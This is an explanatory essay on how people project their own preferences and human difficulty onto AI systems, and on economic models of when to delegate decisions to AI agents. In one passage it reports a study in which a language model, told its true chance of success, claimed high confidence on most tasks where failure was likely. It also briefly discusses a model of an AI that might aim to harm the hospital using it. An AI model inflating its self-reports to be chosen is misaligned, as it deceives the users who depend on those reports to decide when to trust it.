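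People can also stop seeing their own preferences in an AI. When Barak and Costa-Gomes had students play the guessing game against language models, half of them chose a lower number than they had chosen against people, by 18 on average. The change came mainly from 12 of the 72 students, who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks.

### The false consensus effect

Psychologists had studied projection between humans for decades before chatbots existed. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) used this name for people's tendency to see their own choices as relatively common. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers, for example, knows that few people would join him, but he will think it less unusual than other people do.

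In one study of the false consensus effect, an experimenter asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated that 62% of students would do the same, while those who refused estimated 33%. In another study by the same researchers, students read about situations such as being asked to appear in a supermarket's commercial, and estimated what their peers would do before stating their own choice. Their estimates still leaned toward their own choices, so the effect doesn't depend on anchoring to an answer just given. Krueger and Clement (1994) report in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* that earlier research had even found a smaller effect when people answered for themselves first.

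This is usually called a bias because the estimates of 62% and 33% cannot both be right. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that two people with different evidence can reach different estimates without either reasoning badly. Krueger and Clement illustrate this with an urn whose contents nobody knows. A woman who draws a blue chip from it should expect a higher share of blue chips than her fiancé, who hasn't drawn one. Her own taste in films is likewise a sample of one from the population whose tastes she is estimating. Dawes (1999) later complained that researchers call this inference a false consensus effect merely because the single observation is about oneself.

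Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, considers a population that is equally likely to lean towards option A or option B. Each member prefers the option the population leans towards with probability p. A person who prefers A, and knows nothing else, should expect a stranger to prefer A with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 if p is 0.8. Someone who prefers B should be just as confident that the stranger prefers B, so the two disagree even though both have reasoned correctly.

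Dawes's argument justifies giving one's own answer only the weight of a sample of one, and Krueger and Clement tested whether people give it more. They showed 97 students the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", asked whether they agreed, and showed them the answer of another student whom a computer had supposedly picked at random. A random stranger's answer is as informative as one's own about how many people agree, but the students' own answers shifted their final estimates by 21 percentage points and the stranger's by less than 10. When the two answers conflicted, they should have cancelled out, but students who agreed with the statement estimated that 59% of people would agree, while those who disagreed estimated 47%.

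In another of their experiments, students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements. Some were warned about the bias, some saw the true percentage after every estimate, and some got both, but their estimates still followed their own answers too closely. The bias also persisted in a third experiment, in which participants were told that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer.

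These students earned nothing extra for accuracy. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (2000), Engelmann and Strobel paid people for good estimates and gave them representative information about others. Participants showed no false consensus and, if anything, gave their own choices too little weight. In a second paper (2004), they found that the effect returned when people had to make a small effort to retrieve the information. Whether people project too much onto one another therefore seems to depend on how easily they can see what others did. He et al. paid for accuracy, but their participants had no information about other people's choices to use or neglect.

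### How much projection onto an AI would be rational?

An AI is not a member of the human population, so a person's own choice is not a sample of what AIs choose. Dawes's argument applies to an AI only if we also assume that the AI chooses as the average human would. Someone might believe this because language models learn from human writing. Under that assumption, a person's own choice is evidence about what the average human would choose, and so about what the AI would choose.

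None of the papers discussed here works out how large a slope this reasoning would justify. The calculation below is therefore new, although it uses He and colleagues' figures. Suppose that a participant does not know what people choose on average. Before considering her own preference, her best guess is m, and she is uncertain about it by a standard deviation of t. Individual choices vary around the true average with a standard deviation of s. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the correct way to combine her guess with her own choice is

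prediction = m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (own choice − m).

The rational slope is t² / (t² + s²), where t is the participant's uncertainty about the human average and s is how much individuals differ from one another. If she already knew the average, t and the slope would both be zero, because she could learn nothing more about it from her own choice. If t equaled s, the slope would be 0.5.

In the first bet, people's choices had a standard deviation of about 27.7 tokens and the slope was 0.37. For that slope to be rational, t must be

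27.7 × √(0.37 / 0.63) ≈ 21 tokens.

This is a lot of uncertainty. A participant whose best guess was 36 would have to think there was about a one in three chance that the true average was below 15 or above 57. If she considered every average from 0 to 100 equally likely, t, the standard deviation of her uncertainty, would be 29. If t were only 10 tokens, her slope should be 0.12.

But people may well know this little about one another. In the follow-up, the average prediction of people's first bet was only 2 tokens from the truth, but individual predictions had a standard deviation of 22 tokens. Someone who knew how unreliable such guesses are would be right to be uncertain by about 20 tokens, even if some of the spread came from carelessness. So for this bet, the size of the slope alone does not show that anyone reasoned badly.

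Other tasks require more uncertainty than seems likely. For the doubled gift, t would have to be about 27 tokens, close to the 29 that represents complete ignorance. A participant that uncertain could hardly rule out that people give away nearly everything on average. In the waiting task, t would have to be 68 tokens, compared with 72 for complete ignorance over the permitted range of 150 to 400.

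The calculation also assumes that participants expect the AI to behave exactly like the average human. If they expected only half of any difference in human behaviour to carry over to the AI, the rational slope would be half as large. To reach 0.37 in the first bet, their uncertainty would have to exceed 45 tokens, far more than if they knew nothing about what people do. These slopes could therefore be rational only if participants were very unsure what people do and fairly sure that an AI does the same. In that case, those who agreed that AI decisions resemble human ones should have had noticeably steeper slopes than those who didn't, but the difference was only 0.03.

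An experiment could test whether projection is a mistake by telling participants what people chose on average before they predicted the AI's choice. Their own choices would then tell them nothing more about the human average, so rational predictions would no longer vary with those choices. If projection onto AI is as persistent as Krueger and Clement found projection between humans to be, some of it would remain.

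### The slope and the average are separate errors

Dawes's objection concerns how people reason, not whether they are right. Because GPT-4o chose the same for everyone, predictions that rise with a person's own choice must be wrong for many people, however sensible their reasoning. A donor who wrongly expects her agent to be as frugal as she is will lose the same amount of money whether she relied on a bias or a reasonable inference. The finding that people mistakenly project their own preferences onto the AI therefore still holds, but the data from He and colleagues do not establish that doing so is irrational, and the follow-up suggests that it is not peculiar to AI.

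Differences in personal taste cancel out when predictions are averaged, so they cannot explain why the average prediction was wrong. Dawes's argument gives a person reason to think that other people resemble her, but not that an AI resembles other people. The slopes can be defended as rational only if participants assumed that an AI does resemble other people, and that assumption is anthropomorphic projection.

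Guessing that an AI shares one's own preferences may have been reasonable for someone who had never seen a chatbot place a bet or share money, but the guess was wrong about GPT-4o. Participants in the follow-up already predicted other people well, so correcting the mistake would require learning what the AI does rather than more about people.

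## How misjudged alignment could lead to too much delegation

A wrong guess about an AI causes harm only when someone acts on it. He and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI. In the model, anthropomorphic projection and self-projection both cause over-delegation, and people can end up worse off than if they had no AI. These results come from the model rather than from observed behavior, and describe what people would do if they acted on their mistaken predictions.

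### Three ways to decide

The donor in the earlier example has an AI agent. She wants to give more if the charity is effective and less if it is wasteful, but she has to study it to find out. In the model, seven quantities describe her situation.

| Symbol | Meaning in the donor's case |
|---|---|
| ω | What the average person would want to give this charity if he knew the facts, compared with his gift to a typical charity |
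| σ² | The variance of ω, or how much the right gift differs from charity to charity |
| θ | How much more than the average person this donor likes to give (negative if she likes to give less) |
| c | What studying the charity costs her in time and effort |
| b | The AI's bias, or how much more it gives than the average person would want |
| r | The share of the AI's bias that she anticipates |
| ρ | Her self-projection slope |

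Her ideal gift is ω + θ. If the charity receives a different amount, a, she loses (a − ω − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. She knows her own taste θ and the cost c, but she knows only that ω is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ².

She could give a default amount, θ, which is what she would give to a typical charity. She would then miss her ideal by ω, and the average of ω² is the variance, σ², so her expected payoff is −σ².

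She could also study the charity. In the simplest version of the model, she then learns ω exactly, so she gives the ideal amount and loses only the effort, for a payoff of −c.

Her remaining option is to delegate, which costs no effort. The AI knows ω but not her taste, and gives ω + b. It misses her ideal by b − θ. The bias may differ from one charity to the next, and if it averages out to zero, her expected payoff is

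−(E[b²] + θ²),

where E[b²] is the average of the squared bias. The first term is her loss because the AI doesn't choose as people in general would want, and the second is her loss because her tastes are unusual.

However, she expects the AI to give ω + rb + ρθ. She notices only part of its bias and imagines that it partly shares her taste. She therefore expects a payoff from delegating of

−(r²E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²θ²).

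She delegates if this looks better than both other options, that is, if

r²E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²θ² < min(σ², c).

The donor delegates when the loss she expects from the AI's choice is smaller than both the loss from acting on a default and the cost of studying. A donor with correct beliefs has r = 1 and ρ = 0, so she compares the true loss with the same two numbers. Since r and 1 − ρ are never more than 1, a donor who projects never overestimates the loss from delegating, so she can err only by delegating too much.

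Delegating to a biased AI can be the right choice, especially when a problem is hard to understand. If studying gives the donor only a noisy estimate of ω, with error variance σₛ², then c in the condition becomes c + σ²σₛ² / (σ² + σₛ²). With both variances equal to 1, she would lose 0.5 on average even if studying took no effort. If the AI's bias led to a loss of 0.4, delegating would be her best option, whatever the value of c.

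### A better AI that leaves its user worse off

To isolate anthropomorphic projection, He and colleagues assume that everybody has the same tastes (θ = 0). They prove that an AI can become better aligned on every problem and still make its user worse off. The numbers below illustrate their proof but are not from the paper.

Let σ² be 1, so that the donor's average loss under the default is 1. Suppose that she perceives half of the AI's bias (r = 0.5), and that the bias is the same for every charity. Because the loss is the square of the bias, she expects only a quarter of the true loss. If the bias is 2.1, the true loss is 4.41 and she expects 1.10. This is still worse than the default, so she never delegates, which is the right decision even though her belief is badly wrong.

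Now suppose the company improves the AI and its bias falls to 1.9. She expects to lose 0.90 by delegating, which is less than she would lose by giving her usual amount without thinking about it, so she delegates whenever the effort of studying would outweigh that loss. Her true loss each time she delegates is 3.61, much more than if she had given her usual amount.

Her overall loss from this depends on how often c, the loss from studying, is large. Let c be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. With the old AI, she studies half the time, losing 0.5 on average, and acts on the default the other half, losing 1 each time. Her average payoff is −0.75. With the new AI, she studies in 45% of cases, losing 0.45 on average, and delegates in the other 55%, losing 3.61 each time. Her average payoff falls to −2.18.

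| AI's bias | Loss she expects from delegating | True loss | How often she delegates | Her average payoff | Payoff with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 4.41 | never | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | 3.61 | 55% | −2.18 | −0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 72% | −1.70 | −0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 88% | −0.89 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 97% | −0.24 | −0.23 |

The damage comes entirely from her change in behaviour. Under any fixed rule for when to delegate, a smaller bias could only have helped her. A donor with correct beliefs would ignore the AI until its bias fell below 1 and would gain from every improvement after that. The donor who projects is worse off than she would be with no AI until the bias falls below about 0.91. Once the AI is very good, her misperception hardly matters, because delegating is nearly always right.

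A donor who perceived less of the bias would delegate too much over a wider range of bias values. At r = 0.15, which is typical of the experiment's estimates, she would keep delegating some decisions until the bias reached about 6.7.

### People with moderately unusual tastes

He and colleagues then consider self-projection alone. The AI now has no bias (b = 0) and always gives what the average person would want, so it suits average people perfectly and others less well. If people's beliefs are correct, being further from the average never makes them better off.

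With self-projection, that is no longer true. Suppose the slope is 0.4, close to the typical slope in the experiment, and σ² is still 1. A donor whose taste differs from the average by 1.5 actually loses 1.5², or 2.25, when she delegates. But she believes the AI already shares 40% of that difference, so she expects its choice to miss her ideal by only 0.9, a loss of 0.81. She therefore delegates whenever c, the cost of studying, is above 0.81. With c spread evenly between 0 and 2 as before, her average payoff is −1.50.

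Another donor's taste differs from the average by 1.8. She makes the same mistake, but still expects a loss of 1.17 from delegating, which is worse than the default. She never delegates, and her average payoff is −0.75. Although the AI suits her less than it suits the first donor, she loses half as much.

Donors whose tastes are more than σ / (1 − ρ) from the average, or 1.67 here, never delegate, just as they would if their beliefs were correct. Donors between 1 and 1.67 from the average sometimes delegate when they never should. Those closer than 1 should sometimes delegate, but they do so too often unless their tastes are exactly average.

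Self-projection this strong can still leave people better off on average with AI than without it. If tastes follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the same assumptions give an average payoff of −0.53, compared with −0.75 without an AI and −0.41 with correct beliefs, so people would get about two thirds of the possible benefit. But this average hides the losses of the roughly one in four people whose tastes lie between 0.93 and 1.67 from the mean, who would be better off with no AI.

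### If the AI's bias does not average out

The rule that projection never leads to too little delegation depends on the AI's bias averaging out to zero, or on everyone sharing the same tastes. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the bias averages out within one kind of decision, because GPT-4o gave more than people did in all four giving tasks that both answered.

A consistently generous AI suits generous people. Suppose it always gives 2.5 more than the average person would want, and a donor also wants to give 2.5 more than average. The AI would always choose exactly what she wants. But with r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, she expects it to give only 1.375 more than the average person would want. She expects to lose 1.27 by delegating, so she prefers the default and never uses the AI. Such under-delegation is plausible, since even participants as generous as GPT-4o tended to predict that it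 would give less than it did.

In the model, projection leads people to expect an AI's choices to be closer to human choices than they are. This makes delegation look too attractive to people whose tastes are near the average, while some people with unusual tastes will undervalue it.

### Learning from experience

The donor in the model decides once and gets no feedback. In practice, she might use the same agent for fifty gifts and notice, without researching any charity, that it gives away half her budget on average when she had expected about a quarter. If the agent instead gave too much to some charities and too little to others, the average would look right, and she would have to study individual cases to find the problem.

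People may also learn too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Participants who were more confident that the AI would be correct were also more likely to delegate to it. This supports the model's assumption that people act on their beliefs, though the finding is about beliefs in an AI's accuracy, not beliefs about whether it shares a person's preferences.

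In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat repeated delegation as a learning problem. In their preliminary simulations, a simple algorithm tried both delegating and deciding alone, and gradually favoured whichever had worked better. It moved towards the better choice in various set-ups. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because even a single bad outcome may be unacceptable.

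Delegating to an AI also affects how much a person can learn about it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who finds out how well an AI performs only when she delegates to it. In this model, a user who delegates too much at least gets evidence of her mistake, while one who wrongly avoids the AI gets none.

She could ask the AI how likely it is to succeed, but its answer may be unreliable if it benefits from being chosen. Arghal and colleagues put a language model in this position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where they had told it failure was likely. They calculate that reports like these would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if users understood the AI's incentives, because the reports no longer contain the information users need.

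### Keeping the final say

In the model, delegation is final. In the survey of 289 US adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, however, participants often wrote that they wanted an AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final decision.

A small extension of the model suggests how much this would help. Suppose that the donor sees the AI's proposed gift and can change it without penalty. If the AI has a constant bias of 1.9 and the donor perceives half of it, she subtracts 0.95 from every proposal. She believes that she has fully corrected the bias, so she never studies a charity herself. The remaining bias gives her a payoff of −0.90 each time, which is much better than the −2.18 she got by delegating but still worse than the −0.75 she would have had with no AI.

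The self-projecting donor whose taste is 1.5 above average gains more from the right to change a proposal. The unbiased AI proposes what the average person would want. She thinks the proposal already includes 0.6 of her extra generosity, so she adds 0.9 when she should add 1.5. She loses 0.36, compared with 1.50 when she could delegate but not override.

These figures assume that she considers and adjusts each proposal, but a busy person might simply approve it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval.

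### Personalised agents

The AI in the model makes the same choice for everyone, but an agent with information about its user could adapt. He et al. suggest interpreting θ in that case as whatever part of the user's taste the agent has missed. In an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington without mentioning that she hates long layovers. The agent may then buy her a non-refundable ticket with a very long one.

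AI agents can be personalised with little information. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent given two of a person's choices between lotteries predicted later choices as well as one given the person's written instructions. Participants struggled to describe their own preferences, and when an AI wrote the instructions instead, the agents did about as well as those given all 13 choices.

In He and colleagues' model, partial personalisation can still leave people worse off. Suppose an agent learns a sixth of the peculiarity of the donor at 1.8, leaving 1.5 unlearned. If she goes on projecting 40% of what remains, she starts to delegate and her average payoff drops from −0.75 to −1.50. As with the better-aligned AI, she delegates because the agent has improved, but it hasn't improved enough to justify her trust. Nobody has measured whether people project as strongly onto an agent that knows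 them. He and colleagues think they may, since people also project their current tastes onto their own past and future selves.

### When alignment is uncertain

The donor who projects onto an AI is wrongly confident about how well it is aligned. Other researchers have asked what a careful person should do if she admits she doesn't know.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that a person deciding whether to delegate to an agent should weigh its alignment alongside the accuracy of its beliefs and its "reach", meaning which decisions and opportunities are open to it. They prove that she should let the agent make every possible decision for her only if learning what it believed and valued would lead her to adopt its preferences between any two options. Delegating in a particular context requires much less. For example, people reasonably use financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because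 the advisers know more.

One of their examples shows how accuracy and alignment trade off. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob learns one of the two values the box does not contain, but his payoff from opening it is equally likely to be 4 higher than Alice's or 3 lower. When it is higher, he always opens the box. When it is lower, he opens it only if he learns that it does not contain −5, so he leaves some boxes shut that are worth 3 or 8 to Alice. If Alice delegates to Bob, she gets 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding for herself.

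If Bob had shared Alice's payoffs, his information would have raised her average payoff to 2.33. If Alice projected her own values onto Bob, she would expect 2.33, delegate, and get 1.92. Herrmann and colleagues do not study this mistake, since the people in their framework reason correctly about what they don't know. But their method depends on a person's estimate of how well the agent is aligned, which projection would distort.

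Access to more options can make up for misalignment. In another example, Alice can encounter three boxes, and Bob can encounter the same three plus two that never lose money. They reason alike and want the same things. If they open only the boxes worth opening, Alice's boxes are worth an average of 0.67 each and Bob's 1.90. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob even if he charges a fee of 1.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) takes a more pessimistic approach. A designer, such as a hospital, must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, while leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. The hospital knows what share of patients would benefit, but not which ones. An AI could use scans or genetic data to identify them. The hospital doesn't know whether the AI's goal is to help or harm it, so it takes a weighted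 average of its best-case and worst-case payoffs.

Suppose 4/9 of patients would benefit from a treatment, and the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. The hospital gives the AI unlimited data and has it choose 4/9 of patients to treat. In the best case, the AI picks exactly those who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. In the worst case, it picks only patients who wouldn't, for a payoff of −4/9. The weighted average is −1/9, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody. Treating fewer patients would reduce the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same amount. With unlimited data, the hospital should rely on the AI only if the worst case gets a weight below one half.

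Restricting the data works better. Suppose the hospital provides only data that cannot be used to single out patients with less than a one in three chance of benefiting, and lets the AI choose a sixth of all patients for treatment. A helpful AI can still find a sixth who certainly benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. The worst a harmful AI can do is choose patients of whom a third benefit, for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted average is now 1/36, so some delegation is worthwhile even though the hospital is more worried about harm than hopeful of benefit.

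Fudenberg and Liang also find that reliance is safest where the hospital's own information is least decisive. In an example with three age groups, treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it should stop relying on the AI first for the oldest group, then for the middle group, and finally for the youngest.

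In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they suggest that the weight on the worst case can stand for the probability that the AI is misaligned. Suppose a hospital puts this probability at 40% when it is really 60%, and must either give the AI unlimited data or not use it at all. If 4/9 of its patients would benefit from treatment, the hospital would rely on the AI, expecting to gain 0.09 per patient, but would lose 0.09 instead. As in He and colleagues' model, the hospital delegates too much because it misjudges alignment, though here the mistake is about the AI's goals rather than its tastes.

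The AI in *Friend or Foe* is either wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, and the hospital decides only once. In the giving tasks, GPT-4o fell between those extremes. It gave away more than most people would have wanted, but its choices were not aimed at leaving them as badly off as possible. Precautions designed for a hostile AI could lead a donor to reject an agent that is only a little too generous, even when its mistakes would harm her less than having to study every charity herself.

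## Judging an AI by what humans find hard

In He and colleagues' model, the donor's agent always understands the charity, and the donor misjudges only the agent's taste. In practice she also has to judge what the agent can do, usually from a few things she has seen it get right or wrong. With a person, a few are often enough, because human abilities come in a fairly predictable order. Someone who can do long division, for example, can almost certainly add. Difficulty projection is the assumption that an AI's abilities come in the same order.

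Dreyfuss and Raux tested this assumption in three settings. Participants forecast how ChatGPT would do on school maths, divided maths problems between an AI and other people, and judged a chatbot that gives advice to parents.

### Why an easy mistake counts for more

Their explanation starts with how people judge one another. An observer assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a field such as maths, and that each problem has a single level of difficulty. The observer expects abler people to do better on every problem, and everyone to do worse on harder ones. Because the observer also expects nearly all able people to solve easy problems but many to fail hard ones, they treat failing an easy problem as a strong sign of low ability and failing a hard one as a weaker sign.

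Suppose that an observer thinks a stranger is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong solvers get 99% of easy problems right and 60% of hard ones. Weak solvers get 80% and 15%. If the stranger fails an easy problem, the observer should become almost certain that he is weak, because weak solvers fail such problems 20 times as often as strong ones do. Weak solvers fail hard problems only about twice as often, so a hard failure should change the observer's mind much less. The table shows what the observer should believe in each case. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

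| The stranger's result | Chance that he is strong | Chance that he solves another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 38% |
| Fails an easy problem | 5% | 17% |
| Fails a hard problem | 32% | 29% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 40% |
| Solves a hard problem | 80% | 51% |

This is sound reasoning about people. To apply it to an AI, the observer needs to know which problems are hard for the AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that people fill this gap with what is hard for humans:

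perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty.

The degree of projection, λ, is 0 for someone who knows what is hard for the AI and 1 for someone who assumes that the same things are hard for it as for people. Someone with a λ of 1 may believe that the AI is better at maths than anyone she has met and still expect it to fail first on the problems that people find hardest.

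### Forecasting ChatGPT's results on school maths

For the first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths and science test for schoolchildren. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong. Difficulty ranged from zero to more than 90%.

They then gave each problem once to the version of ChatGPT 3.5 available in August 2023. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person. How hard people found a problem was practically useless for predicting whether ChatGPT would fail it, because it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the ones that almost every adult solved.

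In December 2023, other participants each saw ten of these problems. They answered each problem themselves and then estimated the chance that ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222 participants) had answered it correctly. They earned more for accurate estimates. The researchers never mentioned difficulty and did not tell the people forecasting ChatGPT that others were forecasting humans, so the instructions did not prompt a comparison.

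The forecasts for ChatGPT still followed human difficulty. Participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, but its actual success rate was roughly 80% on both. Their forecasts for people fell more steeply, from about 85% to 30%, and were much more informative. A forecast 10 points higher went with an actual success rate about 6 points higher for people, but less than 1 point higher for ChatGPT.

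For each 10-point rise in human difficulty, forecasts fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for people. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that forecasts fell more slowly for ChatGPT because participants thought it was very good at maths. Someone very good at maths does well even on hard problems, so forecasts for such a person should also fall slowly. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, forecasts for people fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The smaller fall for ChatGPT therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants projected only about half of human difficulty onto it.

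The researchers also tested whether an easy failure did more damage than a hard one. Participants forecast a result on one of the ten hardest problems, learned how ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and forecast again. If ChatGPT had failed a problem that 9% of people get wrong, forecasts fell by about 5 points more than if it had failed one that 77% get wrong. If it had succeeded, forecasts rose by about 13 points more for a very hard problem than for a very easy one. For human solvers the corresponding differences were about 11 and 16 points. (All four figures apply the researchers' fitted slopes to the average difficulty of the problems they used.)

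The 5-point difference is better evidence of difficulty projection than the 13-point one. Every forecast in this part concerned a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem might have raised expectations simply because the two problems were alike, whatever participants believed about ability. Similarity would also have made a failure on a hard problem lower expectations more than a failure on an easy one, but the easy failure lowered them more.

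ChatGPT 3.5 fit human expectations unusually badly. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. GPT-4 solved nearly all the easy ones and did only slightly worse as difficulty rose. Bard's success rate fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty, close to the slope that participants expected of ChatGPT. Projecting human difficulty onto Bard would therefore have given roughly the right direction and size of the effect, although difficulty still explained very little of which problems it failed.

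### All or nothing

A wrong forecast might not matter much if people corrected it with experience. So Dreyfuss and Raux ask what someone who keeps projecting would believe after seeing many results. They imagine a firm with two kinds of task, one easy for humans and one hard. The firm can give either kind to people or to an AI. It knows how good people are at both, but it sees how the AI performs only on the tasks it gives to the AI.

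A firm's decision is stable when its results give the firm no reason to change it. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The firm settles on whichever level of AI ability best explains the results it sees, but it never drops the assumption that a single level explains everything.

Under full projection, using the AI for only one kind of task is never stable, even when it would be the best decision. For example, people in the second experiment solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. With these success rates, the firm should give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people. The table below shows what a fully projecting firm would infer instead, using the Rasch model, the simplest of the one-ability models that test designers use to score exams. The application of the model to these figures is new.

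| Problems given to the AI | Results the firm sees | Inferred success on easy problems | Inferred success on hard problems | What the firm does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 66% on hard | 96% | 66% | Gives the AI everything |
| Easy only | 66% on easy | 66% | 14% | Stops using the AI |
| Both | 66% on each | 90% | 42% | Keeps giving the AI everything |
| None | Nothing | Whatever it already believed | Whatever it already believed | Has no reason to start |

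A firm that starts with the best arrangement, in which the AI handles only the hard problems, sees it do far better on them than people. The firm infers that the AI is brilliant, expects it to solve 96% of the easy problems as well, and hands those over too. The AI solves only 66% of them. But the firm has to explain both sets of results with a single level of ability, and the level that fits them best makes the AI better than people at everything. The firm therefore attributes the disappointing results on easy problems to bad luck, however many of them it sees.

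Not using the AI is always stable because, as in Arghal and colleagues' model, a firm that wrongly avoids it gets no evidence of its mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux extend the model to an AI that improves over time, and find that a firm that judges the AI by what humans find hard adopts it too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

### Sixty choices between a person and an AI

The second experiment tested part of this theory. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that people project human difficulty more strongly onto an AI that seems human, so they varied how the AI was presented while keeping its answers the same. Some participants saw "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice and without reference to a human being.

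Participants saw 60 problems, half easy for humans and half hard, with a coloured border marking the difficulty. For each problem, they chose either the AI or a random person to solve it, learned whether their choice had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

The researchers chose the success rates in the table above to make over-adoption as tempting as possible. The final decision had four possible outcomes:

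| Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| People (78%) | AI (66%) | 72% |
| AI (66%) | AI (66%) | 66% |
| People (78%) | People (23%) | 50.5% |
| AI (66%) | People (23%) | 44.5% |

With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI everything, compared with 15% with the black box. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). The experiment measured over-delegation directly, because participants actually delegated and the success rates are known.

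Giving everything to the AI lowered expected success from 72% to 66%, or by just over one problem in 20. Not using it at all would have lowered success by more than four problems in 20. The 19-point difference between the two presentations therefore changes success by only about one percentage point on average. The loss would be larger wherever an AI falls further behind people on the easy tasks.

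The two groups had only 58 and 59 people, so the difference in over-adoption is between 20 people and 9. Given the researchers' standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 35 percentage points. These groups were also a second sample. In the first, with 150 and 159 people, Dreyfuss and Raux also found less over-adoption with the black box, as they had predicted before collecting the data, but the share who chose best did not increase. They noticed that many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for humans, so they repeated the experiment with the labels "grade school" and "high school". The evidence for less over-adoption therefore comes from more than 400 people across both samples, while decisions improved only with the clearer labels.

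It is less certain that projection caused the difference. A participant who projected fully, after watching the AI solve 66% of each kind of problem, should have ended up expecting it to do much better on the easy ones. On average, the people who used Morgan ended up expecting it to solve 71% of the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones, having learned that its success did not depend on how hard a problem was for humans.

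But they also estimated that people would solve 72% of the easy problems, so Morgan seemed about as good at them as people, and giving it both kinds of problem would have looked nearly harmless. Participants with the black box expected it to solve 61% of the easy problems and people to solve 69%, which gave them a much better reason to divide the work. The human-like presentation may therefore have led people to over-delegate by raising their general opinion of the AI.

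Dreyfuss and Raux considered this possibility. Participants did expect less of the black box from the start, but the difference in over-adoption stayed at about 20 points when the researchers adjusted for initial beliefs. Even after 60 trials, people who thought Morgan was good at easy problems tended to think it was good at hard ones, whereas for the black box the two beliefs had become almost unrelated. One would expect this if some participants still judged Morgan by a single level of ability, though the averages suggest that not many did.

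### Useless answers that no person would give

The third experiment concerned a chatbot in real use: Dewey, the "AI librarian" on ParentData.org, a pregnancy and parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to the closest one in a prepared stock and displays an answer that the website's staff have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice on something the user didn't ask about.

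Some of these failures look much stranger than others. One parent asked for the best car seat and got advice on where in the car to install one. Another asked the same question and got a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer is useful, but a person who was half listening might have given the first.

Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of mistaken answers in real conversations where the two answers were rated equally useful but a human was more likely to make one mistake than the other. They asked parents to rate how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. Both answers in each pair had the same median usefulness rating. For example, when users asked about eating chicken salad during pregnancy, the median parent gave a 23% chance that a person would respond with advice about leafy greens and a 3% chance that they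 would respond with advice about chicken liver.

In the main experiment, 905 people who had young children, were expecting or were trying to conceive read three good answers from Dewey and then two bad ones. About half saw more human-like mistakes in the bad answers, and the rest saw stranger ones. Both groups lost confidence after the bad answers, but the strange mistakes reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more and their trust by 75% more. After the first bad answer, trust was about three quarters of a point lower on a seven-point scale in the group that saw strange mistakes.

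Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to the website's articles. Among those who had seen the more human mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) asked Dewey a question. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

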